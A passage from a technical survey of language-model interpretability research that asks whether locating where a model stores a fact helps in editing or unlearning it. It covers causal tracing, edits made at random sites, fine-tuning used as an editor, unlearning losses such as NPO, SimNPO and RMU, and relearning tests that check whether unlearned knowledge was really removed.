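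Two other results are more telling. First, ROME rewrote facts with near-perfect success even in layers where tracing found little sign of them. Second, tracing explained only another 2.4 percentage points of the variation in success on rephrased prompts, where edits succeed less uniformly. It had plenty of room to help there, since the choice of layer explained only 27.9 percent. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for rewriting, rephrasing and leaving neighboring facts unchanged, the average was somewhat negatively related to tracing at most layers.

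They also considered whether GPT-J might store part of each fact in every layer, in which case any edit would reach part of the storage site. To test this, they repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. The conclusion also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of questions and answers, and with another localization method, which sets activations to zero and measures how much the answer's probability falls.

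### Erasing, amplifying and forcing facts

Causal tracing looks for facts a model already knows, so writing in a new falsehood might be the wrong task to test it on. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four variants of the editing problem, each closer to causal tracing in some respect. They ran all of them with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with ordinary gradient descent on one layer or on five, under a cap on how far each weight could move. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Its last two columns give the range over the four editing methods and the largest gain from any of them.

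| Task | Goal of the edit | Variation explained by layer alone | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely still | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
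| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise hides the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact erasure is the editing task most relevant to unlearning, and the one where one would most expect it to help to know where a fact is stored. Hase and colleagues tested it only on the 489 facts to which GPT-J gave a probability of at least 2 percent, so that there was something to erase. Tracing was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. However, they counted an erasure as successful if the probability of the original answer, such as "Spain", fell, and suppressing a fact would lower that probability as well as removing it would.

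Fact forcing has no practical use. It has the same noisy input and target as causal tracing. It was the only task on which tracing made a consistent difference, though a small one, for the two versions of gradient descent. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues hypothesized that an edit in one layer overrides what other layers have written to the residual stream. This fits ROME's success over such a wide range of layers, but they saw a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar to the override hypothesis, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They cited a 2021 study of BERT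 as evidence that a transformer's layers can be interchanged with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cited the same study as evidence that they can't.

Later in 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a mechanism by which such edits can work in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. For example, an MLP block might have two hidden values. The first is 1 when the subject is the Eiffel Tower and 0 when it is the Colosseum, and the second is 0 for both. If the block's second matrix is the single row $(0, 1)$, the block outputs 0 for both subjects and so contributes nothing to the model's knowledge of where either building is. Changing the row to $(5, 1)$ makes the block output 5 for the Eiffel Tower and still 0 for the Colosseum. If later layers treat that 5 as "Rome", the model will place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit works because the block's hidden values distinguish the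 two subjects, even though the block did not store the fact.

Real MLP blocks offer many opportunities for this, because their hidden vectors have several times more entries than their outputs and most directions in them have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found that they could closely imitate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening on one direction of the hidden vector. When they removed the part of that direction which the original matrix ignores, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. They call it an illusion to infer from ROME's success that the edited layer stored the fact. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion is broad enough to cover good explanations, and they attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained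 and evaluated their interventions. The dispute is about explaining a model, whereas an editor is free to create a pathway that was not in use before, as Makelov and colleagues point out.

Causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt. Hase and colleagues conclude that knowing this may not help an editor find where a change would best alter the answer, because the two questions are different. Their conclusion undercuts the many studies that had used successful edits to confirm a localization. Wang and Veitch later strengthened this point with randomly chosen attention heads.

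A less radical reading is possible, because the claim that GPT-J does not store a fact in the edited layer rests entirely on causal tracing, which may be a poor guide to storage. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing the location of the Eiffel Tower with three differently worded prompts and getting layers 16, 12 and 20. This is a single fact, but rewording a prompt does not change the model's weights. Hase and colleagues also found that the layer where a trace peaks depends on how many layers are restored at once. Their experiment therefore shows that causal tracing does not help in choosing which layer to edit for a given fact. It can't settle whether knowing the true storage site would help, since nobody knew where GPT-J stored its facts.

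### What the study left untested

Hase and colleagues tested each edit immediately after making it, and only through the model's outputs. They ran no relearning test, so edits at traced layers might last longer or leave less of the old fact behind. This gap is serious because the case for editing a fact where it is stored depends largely on how the model behaves later and on untested prompts.

They also worked with whole layers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead and reports better edits than methods that rely on causal tracing, but some loss of fluency. The choice of neurons within a layer might still matter even when two layers work equally well for an edit.

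The two localization methods they tried both disturb activations and measure the effect on the answer. Neither separates the components that look a fact up from those that put it into words, a distinction Guo and colleagues consider decisive. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on other methods, using two models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, average tracing effects and average editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In the other, Dream, they did not match in this way, although causal tracing, a gradient-based method and a method that disables MLP blocks all agreed about where recall happens. The mismatch in Dream was therefore not specific to causal tracing. The LLaDA figure compares averages, so it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' result for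 individual facts.

GPT-J was the larger of the two models they tested, and they edited only knowledge expressed in short English statements. They warned against extending their conclusions to bigger models or other kinds of knowledge, and thought interpretability would probably improve editing eventually.

### A layer found by trial

Following Hase and colleagues' advice to ignore the traces and always edit the same good layer still requires choosing where to edit. Researchers choose that layer by trying edits in each layer and keeping the one where they work best, rather than by using tracing to infer a site from how the model recalls a fact.

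In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested whether one fixed layer can work as well as a layer chosen for each fact. They edited every fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. On CounterFact, the best fixed layer rewrote 98.7 percent of facts in GPT-2 XL and essentially all of them in the other two models, compared with 100 percent for layers chosen fact by fact. On a set of biographical texts, the best fixed layer in GPT-2 XL reached 82.6 percent, compared with 89.0 for layers chosen fact by fact and only 68.9 for the layer chosen by causal tracing. Trials on a tenth of the data were enough to find a good layer for the rest. Layers found on one dataset mostly suited the others, but they differed between models.

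So the choice of layer matters, but the best layer depends much more on the model than on the fact being edited. In GPT-2 XL, edits at three random layers succeeded on average on 85 percent of edited prompts and 59 percent of rephrasings. Datta and colleagues raised these figures to 99 and 82 percent by choosing a layer without any trial edits. For each layer, their method computes the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the old answer more likely, and the direction that would make the new answer more likely. It then picks the layer where the two directions overlap most over a sample of facts. This is 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

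Averaged causal tracing also does better than a random choice in their tests, and on GPT-2 XL it usually does nearly as well as their own method. This helps explain why ROME and MEMIT worked so well in the layers Meng and colleagues picked. Averaging traces over many facts can identify a region of a model that is good enough to edit, even if tracing a particular fact adds almost nothing.

Hase and colleagues limited every edit, including those made by gradient descent, to between one and five layers. They never compared these edits with an intervention that could change any weight, so their results don't support letting an optimizer change the whole network.

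## Random sites that work as well as chosen ones

An edit can fail because the site is wrong or because the edit is a poor one for that site. Hase and colleagues compared layers using a few standard editing methods, none of which is guaranteed to find the best edit possible at a given layer. Two 2025 studies, one on truthfulness and one on unlearning, instead use random sites as a control and test whether an intervention works as well there as at sites chosen by localization.

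### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

Wang and Veitch started from a method that seemed to locate truthfulness in a small part of a model. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA through the model. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each attention head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer is true. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best one in LLaMA-7B was right 83.3 percent of the time.

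Li and colleagues kept the heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answers, they added a fixed vector to each head's output. Each vector pointed from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. On Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, this raised the main score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment. The edit acts on activations, but because the vector for each head is always the same, a developer can also build it into the weights as a bias term.

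Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure on 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads, chosen by probing, and then on 16 different sets of 16 random heads. Editing the probed heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and edits to random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

This is weaker evidence that the heads chosen by probing are special than it looks, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its vector will be mostly noise. A random head may therefore do badly only because it gets a bad edit.

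One of Li and colleagues' own results also suggests that the recipe was far from the best available. On LLaMA-7B, shifting the selected heads gave a score of 42.3 percent, while shifting every head gave 35.4 percent. They took this as a reason to intervene on only a few heads. But the best edit to all heads can't be worse than the best edit to some of them, because shifting the other heads by zero gives the same result as the selective edit. The lower score therefore shows that the recipe didn't find the best edit to all heads.

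### The best edit at a site

Wang and Veitch's standard is the best edit at each site, and they search for that edit by fine-tuning. From 60 percent of the TruthfulQA questions they made 6,560 pairs, each with a truthful answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to a question $x$. The optimizer then minimizes

$$\sum_i \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right]^2,$$

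where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi_\phi$ the edited model's. The loss is lowest when the edit has raised the log-odds of the truthful answer over the false one by exactly $1/(2\tau)$. At $\tau = 0.1$ that is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 150. Past that point the optimizer gains nothing by pushing further, so the loss doesn't have the runaway incentive of gradient difference.

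The next step is to confine the edit to chosen heads. In each layer, a matrix $W$ takes the heads' combined output $o$ and writes the result to the residual stream. A rank-one LoRA update adds $ba^\top$ to $W$, which gives

$$(W + ba^\top)\,o = Wo + (a \cdot o)\,b.$$

So the update writes the direction $b$ with a strength of $a \cdot o$, which depends on the text. But $b$ is a direction in the residual stream, where all the heads write, and it doesn't belong to any of them. Wang and Veitch therefore replace $b$ with $Wb$ and split the product by head:

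$$Wo + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h} W_h b_h.$$

Each head now has its own block $b_h$ of 128 numbers, which serves the same purpose as Li and colleagues' fixed vector. Setting $b_h$ to zero for all but the chosen heads restricts the edit to those heads. An edit to a single head has 4,096 trainable numbers in $a$ and 128 in $b_h$, in a model with seven billion weights.

This restriction is looser than it sounds because it limits only what the edit writes, while $a$ still reads every head in the layer. Suppose a layer has two heads with one output each. Head 1 outputs 1 if a question involves a misconception and 0 otherwise, and head 2 always outputs 0. With $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 3)$, the edit adds $3W_2$ to the residual stream whenever a question involves a misconception. This counts as an edit to head 2, even though head 2's output carries no information about the question. The update $W_h b_h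 a^\top$ can also change every column of $W$, so the edit isn't confined to one head's weights. A stricter test would have restricted $a$ as well.

### Random heads with optimized edits

As a benchmark, Wang and Veitch trained the same kind of update with all attention heads available. They call this fine-tuning the full model, although it only makes a rank-one update to each attention block's output matrix. The result was nearly perfect on truthfulness and informativeness combined, far better than with Li and colleagues' method.

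Optimized edits at the 16 probed heads did about as well as this benchmark. Optimized edits at random heads were often just as good, even though the same random sets had failed under the original recipe. Without this control, the result at the probed heads would have been even stronger evidence for localization than before, because editing under 2 percent of the heads had about the same effect as editing all of them.

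Sixteen heads might give an optimizer enough freedom to produce almost any behavior, so Wang and Veitch also tried single heads. Five of the 24 they sampled at random matched the full benchmark, and none of those five had an accurate probe. At that rate, about 200 heads in the model would work, though a sample of 24 is too small for a reliable estimate.

The other 19 heads fell short, so the choice of head matters at this size, even if the probes don't help with it. But a failed edit doesn't prove that no good edit exists at that head, because the optimizer may have missed it. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate 20 times higher for single heads than for all heads together, because edits with fewer heads benefited from higher rates.

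Optimized edits did slightly better at the probed heads than at random ones only when the model had to rank a fixed list of answers instead of generating its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may have more to do with the model's knowledge than with its generation, but they don't consider this result rigorous evidence of localization either.

*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests a possible reason why random sites work. In its experiments, training a random subset of a language model's weights worked as well as training all of them, as measured on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a large model requires moving its weights in only a few independent directions. If that holds, many small sets of weights could contain a good solution. Here too, training very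 few weights required high learning rates.

### Unlearning in random parts of the MLP blocks

Removing knowledge might depend more on location than making a model more truthful does, since the latter mostly draws on knowledge the model already has. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by training Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B to forget a tenth of the invented authors in *TOFU*.

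They worked with value vectors. An MLP block outputs a sum $\sum_i m_i v_i$, where the $m_i$ are its hidden values and the $v_i$, the value vectors, are vectors of weights in its second matrix. In a common view, the value vectors store facts and the hidden values determine how strongly each one contributes.

Lee and colleagues revisited three localization methods. Activations ranks value vectors by the size of their contribution while the model processes the target answers. MemFlex selects vectors whose gradient on the forget set is large and differs in direction from their gradient on the retain set. WAGLE balances forgetting against usefulness. For each method, they used negative preference optimization to change only the top-ranked 10 percent of vectors, then compared the result with that of changing a random 10 percent.

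Unlearning methods that remove more of the target knowledge usually also preserve less of the rest, which makes them hard to compare. To address this, Lee and colleagues used a technique from *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024). They averaged the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, producing a series of models from no unlearning to full unlearning.

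Their first score, AUES, is based on extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer is enough for the model to complete the rest. If it takes the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. AUES is the area under the curve that plots forgetting against retention on this measure. The second score, MU95, uses *TOFU*'s statistical comparison with a clean model, at the point where general performance has dropped to 95 percent of its original level. Its scale is logarithmic, and 0 means no detected difference from the clean model. Higher is better for both scores.

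| Vectors changed | Llama AUES | Llama MU95 | OLMo AUES | OLMo MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors score best in every column. Their gap over WAGLE in AUES on Llama is within the variation between random draws, but most of the other gaps are larger. Qian and colleagues also found that a random support came close to the best method on a variant of the same data.

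Lee and colleagues checked whether their setup explained the result. With 5 percent of the vectors instead of 10, or with a different unlearning objective, WAGLE had a slightly higher AUES than random selection but a lower MU95. Because they had adapted WAGLE to score vectors instead of individual weights, they also ran the original version on 80 percent of the weights. Random selection still did better on both scores. This last check is weak because any two selections of 80 percent share at least three-quarters of their weights.

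### Facts trained into known vectors

The localization methods may have lost simply because they are bad at finding where knowledge is stored. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they had chosen the storage site themselves:

1. They trained a clean model on the retain set only.
2. They picked a random 10 percent of the value vectors and trained the model on the forget set, with all other weights frozen. The new knowledge could therefore enter only through those vectors.
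3. They ran unlearning twice from this point. The "Oracle" run could change only the storage vectors, and the "Random" run could change only an equally large random set from outside them.

This experiment used five random seeds and four unlearning objectives. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, NPO is negative preference optimization, DPO trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget examples toward a random direction. The table gives the average AUES.

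| Objective | Llama, Random | Llama, Oracle | OLMo, Random | OLMo, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Across both scores, the storage site had the better average in 9 of the 16 comparisons and the random site in 7. No p-value was below 0.31. The choice of objective mattered far more than the site. On a second dataset of invented personal records, the AUES was 0.482 at the storage site and 0.473 elsewhere, and the difference was again not significant.

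Five seeds can't prove that two sites are equal. A large difference in AUES would have shown up, but MU95 is noisier. With NPO on Llama, for example, MU95 averaged −8.56 at the storage site and −9.45 at the random one, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.9, so noise could hide a modest advantage for the storage site.

Lee and colleagues suspected that the objectives failed to make use of the information about location, since none of them specifies what a value vector should become, so they trained each layer's MLP output to match that of the clean model. Changing random vectors reproduced the clean outputs about as well as changing the storage vectors. They conclude that the set of weights to change for effective unlearning is "not strictly determined".

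A block with two value vectors, each a single number, shows how this can happen. In the clean model $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 1$, and learning a fact raises $v_1$ to 2. On a prompt with hidden values (1, 1), the output rises from 1 to 3. Unlearning can bring it back to 1 either by resetting $v_1$ to 0 or by lowering $v_2$ to −1.

| Hidden values | Clean model | After learning | Reset $v_1$ to 0 | Lower $v_2$ to −1 |
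|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The two changes are equivalent on the first prompt only. On the second, lowering $v_2$ leaves the fact in place, and on the third it damages something unrelated. A real block has thousands of value vectors, so an optimizer can spread the compensation across many of them and keep such errors small on the training text, though they may still show up on other text.

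By Wang and Veitch's standard, this experiment compares what current unlearning objectives achieve at two sites, rather than the best possible edit at each. The best edit at the storage site is known here, because the model differs from the clean one only in the storage vectors. Restoring their earlier values would recover the clean model exactly and give an MU95 of 0, and no objective came near that. In an ordinary model, though, a developer has no copy of the earlier values to restore.

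Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that training a fact into a fixed tenth of the value vectors is artificial. Their result may not carry over to models that learned the knowledge while all their weights were trainable.

### What a successful edit proves about storage

A successful edit at a site is evidence of storage there only to the extent that edits usually fail elsewhere. In Alpaca-7B, optimized edits for truthfulness worked at 5 of 24 random heads, or about 21 percent. If exactly one of the model's 1,024 heads stored truthfulness and an edit there was certain to work, a success at a given head would multiply the odds that it was the right one by about 1/0.21, or 4.8. That would raise the chance from 1 in 1,024 to roughly 1 in 200. A success is even weaker evidence for sets of 16 heads, where random choices often succeeded.

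Lee and colleagues' controlled experiment also shows that behavioral success doesn't require changing the storage site. Their Random runs scored as well as the Oracle runs, even though every storage vector kept the values it had after the model learned the forget set.

Wang and Veitch point out that localization can mean several things. In the weakest sense, it means only that an edit at a site can change the behavior, and any successful edit proves that. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require showing that the model can't do without those heads, a much stronger claim that neither study tested.

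Steering and blocking tests can give different results in models that read images. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 sets of 100 attention heads that standard scores had picked out in Qwen3-VL-8B. When they forced the heads to attend to one part of a picture, using the standard steering strength, none of the 12 sets steered the answer significantly better than random sets from the same layers. A pilot suggested that some chosen sets do differ from random ones when the steering is weaker. When they instead blocked the heads' access to the picture, two of the 12 sets each lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 12 percentage points, while blocking random sets had almost no effect. The experiment concerns the use of visual information, not stored facts, but it shows that a chosen site can differ from random ones in a way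 that steering doesn't reveal.

Random and chosen sites that work equally well may also differ in their side effects. Wang and Veitch checked whether answers remained informative and how far the model's next-token predictions had moved from the original. Lee and colleagues measured more, including the model's memory of the other invented authors and its knowledge of real authors and general facts, and found no clear advantage for the storage site. *CLUE* (2025) reports that localized methods preserve other abilities much better than fine-tuning without localization. However, that advantage could come from changing fewer weights rather than the right ones. Lee and colleagues controlled for this by comparing sets of weights of equal size.

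Neither study tested whether the changes last. Wang and Veitch evaluated their edits on held-out questions from the same benchmark and didn't retrain the edited models. Lee and colleagues ran no relearning test. Their use of extraction strength helps a little, because Wang and colleagues found that this measure was more robust than others when they attacked unlearned models with retraining, probes and adversarial prompts. But robustness there meant ranking models consistently before and after an attack, which doesn't show that changes made at two sites with equal scores would withstand an attack equally well.

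The relearning argument from the three-weight network is a reason to expect a difference, because the Random runs left the stored facts in place, so retraining could recover them.

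## Edits and removals found by optimization alone

The experiments with random sites show that a good optimizer doesn't need the right site. But the case for optimizing directly depends on two things they don't show: that ordinary training can edit facts as well as the specialized editors, and that knowledge it removes stays removed.

### Fine-tuning as an editor

Fine-tuning has long been the weak baseline in research on editing. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, it either damaged neighboring facts or failed when the prompt was rephrased. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), however, it matched or beat specialized editors at making many edits at once, partly because it trained only on the words of the new answer.

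Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced much of fine-tuning's poor record to the order of training. The code behind earlier comparisons trained the model on one fact until it had memorized it, then moved on to the next. They call this depth-first. Ordinary training is breadth-first and goes through the whole dataset several times in small batches.

Yang and colleagues used depth-first and breadth-first training to make 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. After depth-first training, 75.3 percent of the edits worked, compared with 99.7 percent after breadth-first training. Later edits had overwritten earlier ones in the depth-first run, where 96 percent of the edits in the last fifth of the data worked but only 51 percent of those in the first fifth. In Mistral-7B, changing only the order from depth-first to breadth-first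 raised success from 41.1 to 100 percent. Larger batches then reduced the damage to general abilities.

They also tested where to fine-tune. In Llama they tried 160 places, with five choices of what to train in each of the 32 layers. Nearly all of them gave almost perfect success on the edited prompts. Tuning early layers worked better on rephrasings, and tuning late layers did less damage to general abilities. They chose the place for each model by trial, for example one MLP matrix in layer 22 of Llama, and called the resulting method LocFT-BF.

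The table shows results after 3,000 ZsRE edits. AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method that restricts each change to preserve existing knowledge, and RLEdit trains a second network to generate the changes. General ability is average accuracy on five standard benchmarks.

| Method | Llama: edited prompts | Llama: rephrasings | Llama: general ability | Mistral: edited prompts | Mistral: general ability |
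|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | – | 57.3% | – | 44.8% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% | 24.3% | 18.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% | 3.3% | 15.1% |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% | 98.9% | 42.7% |

Across three models and three datasets, LocFT-BF beat the next best method on edited prompts by an average of 33.7 percentage points. It generalized poorly on CounterFact, where the generalization test puts irrelevant text before the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, 11.8 percent of its edits passed that test, compared with 40.9 percent for MEMIT, which trains on such prompts. Yang and colleagues report that LocFT-BF outperforms MEMIT on the test when they add such prompts to its training data. They also made 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights. Of these, 99.8 percent worked on the edited prompt and 57.6 percent on rephrasings,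 while the model's general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5 percent.

This is strong evidence that an editor can work without causal tracing, but LocFT-BF still changes only a small share of the model's weights. Yang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning several layers at once and the whole model, but dropped both because they performed poorly and disrupted general abilities. They don't give figures. The training data seem to have consisted only of the edits, with one question and answer for each fact, so a retain set might have prevented some of the damage. So far, the best fine-tuning result supports choosing a layer by trial, as Datta and colleagues did, rather than letting the optimizer change every weight.

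### Edits that arrive one at a time

The comparison also favors fine-tuning more than it appears to, because breadth-first training returns to every edit repeatedly, while the rival methods received the edits in sequence. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 sequential edits on CounterFact in Llama-3-8B. Batch editing, which computes a single change for all the edits, still worked after 10,000. The breaking point must depend on the setup, since Yang and colleagues still measured 94.3 percent success for AlphaEdit after 3,000 edits on the same dataset and model.

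Liu, Liu and colleagues then derived a sequential rule whose result is identical to batch editing at every step. As in ROME, each edit is a key $k$ that should produce a value $v$. Slightly rearranged, their rule is

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1\,(v_{j+1} - W_j k_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^{\top} A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + \lambda_1 k_{j+1} k_{j+1}^{\top}.$$

The term in brackets is the current matrix's error on the new key. $A$ starts as a summary of the keys the layer normally receives. Each new edit adds its key to $A$, which reduces how much later changes disturb earlier edits. MEMIT's sequential version leaves the earlier edits out of $A$.

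In a small example, the matrix has a single row that starts at $(0, 0)$, $\lambda_1 = 9$, and $A$ starts as the identity matrix. The first edit has a target output of 1 on the key $(1, 0)$ and achieves 0.90. The second has a target of 0 on the overlapping key $(1, 1)$. It lowers the output on the first key to 0.47 if $A$ has no record of the first edit, but only to 0.83 if it does, the same result as making both edits together. In both cases, the output on the second key is below 0.1.

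Such losses add up over thousands of edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on how far the weights can drift. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits for methods like MEMIT, logarithmically for methods like AlphaEdit, and not at all for their own rule. Their rule also doesn't need to store old edits, because $A$ summarizes them, whereas breadth-first fine-tuning has to store them and train on them again whenever new ones arrive.

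Well-run fine-tuning therefore beats the sequential editors that most researchers have used, but it is still unclear whether it beats a locate-then-edit method with the same access to past edits. The form of fine-tuning also matters, since Luo and colleagues found LoRA fine-tuning unstable and too prone to drift for continual updates. These results don't strengthen the case for causal tracing, because the new rule works better by keeping a record of past edits, and its algebra holds for any matrix, whether or not causal tracing selected it.

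### Losses for removal

Removal is harder for an optimizer because there is no new answer to aim for, and the loss used in gradient difference has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent without a retain term drives a model's usefulness to zero within a short time and leaves it writing gibberish. Their alternative, NPO, adapts a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats the forget set as rejected answers and does without preferred ones:

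$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current model's probability for the old answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

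$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the answer is ten times less likely than it was, and 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. On *TOFU*, Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with a retain loss and got reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

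Measuring progress against the original model has a drawback. An answer that has fallen from a probability of 0.9 to 0.09 gets the same weight as one that has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001, although the first is still 90 times as likely. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, therefore removed the original model from the loss and divided by the length of the answer, $|y|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right)\right],$$

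where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. SimNPO pushes hardest on answers that the model still finds likely, word for word, and on short answers, which NPO had trouble removing.

In removing a twentieth of the *TOFU* authors, SimNPO reached a p-value of 0.99 in the comparison with a clean model, against 0.79 for NPO, so its answers were almost indistinguishable from the clean model's on this test. But both methods severely damaged answers about the remaining authors. On a scale where 1 means the answer contains the whole reference answer in order, these fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and to 0.47 with NPO, while the clean model scored 0.97. Most of this loss is hidden in the overall utility score, 0.58 against the clean model's 0.62, because that score also averages in real authors and general facts.

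NPO and SimNPO push on the probabilities of answers and can move any weight in the model. RMU pushes on activations and moves only a few layers. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions standing in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. In its usual form the loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\lVert M_{\theta'}(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\,\lVert M_{\theta'}(x) - M_{\theta}(x) \rVert^2,$$

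where $M$ is the vector of activations at one layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its size. On forget texts, the first term replaces the layer's output with something useless to later layers. The second keeps the output unchanged on retain texts. An early version of the method instead moved activations along the difference between two prompts, one telling the model that it was a novice at a subject and one that it was an expert.

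RMU changes the weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, although no one had located dangerous knowledge in those layers. The researchers found that changing three layers was enough and saved memory. RMU is therefore another method that changes a small set of weights without first locating the knowledge.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A low score on the forget set doesn't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a relearning test to detect suppression. It uses facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing the dates of other 20th-century events doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The tester has the model unlearn all the facts, retrains it on some of them, and then asks about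 the rest. If the model can answer those questions again, the knowledge was suppressed, but if it can't, that doesn't prove the knowledge was removed.

Retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on the rest can show whether the unlearning only hid them. If the model recovers the rest, its weights must still have held them, because a model that had lost them should still be guessing. Retraining on some facts can recover others because the unlearning treated them all alike. If it trained the model to withhold such answers in general, a few examples may be enough to reverse this. Formally, if $Y$ is the true answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal requires $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, meaning that the weights carry no information about which answer was true.

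Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B. The facts came from pretraining: dates of events, general exam questions and a version of the WMDP questions without overlapping items. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, then retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on them after the same retraining}}.$$

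For every method and dataset, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent when unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 percent. This measure slightly overstates recovery because guessing among four options yields 25 percent accuracy. If the original model scored 60 percent and the retrained one 53, the recovery rate would be 88 percent, but the model would have regained 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80 percent.

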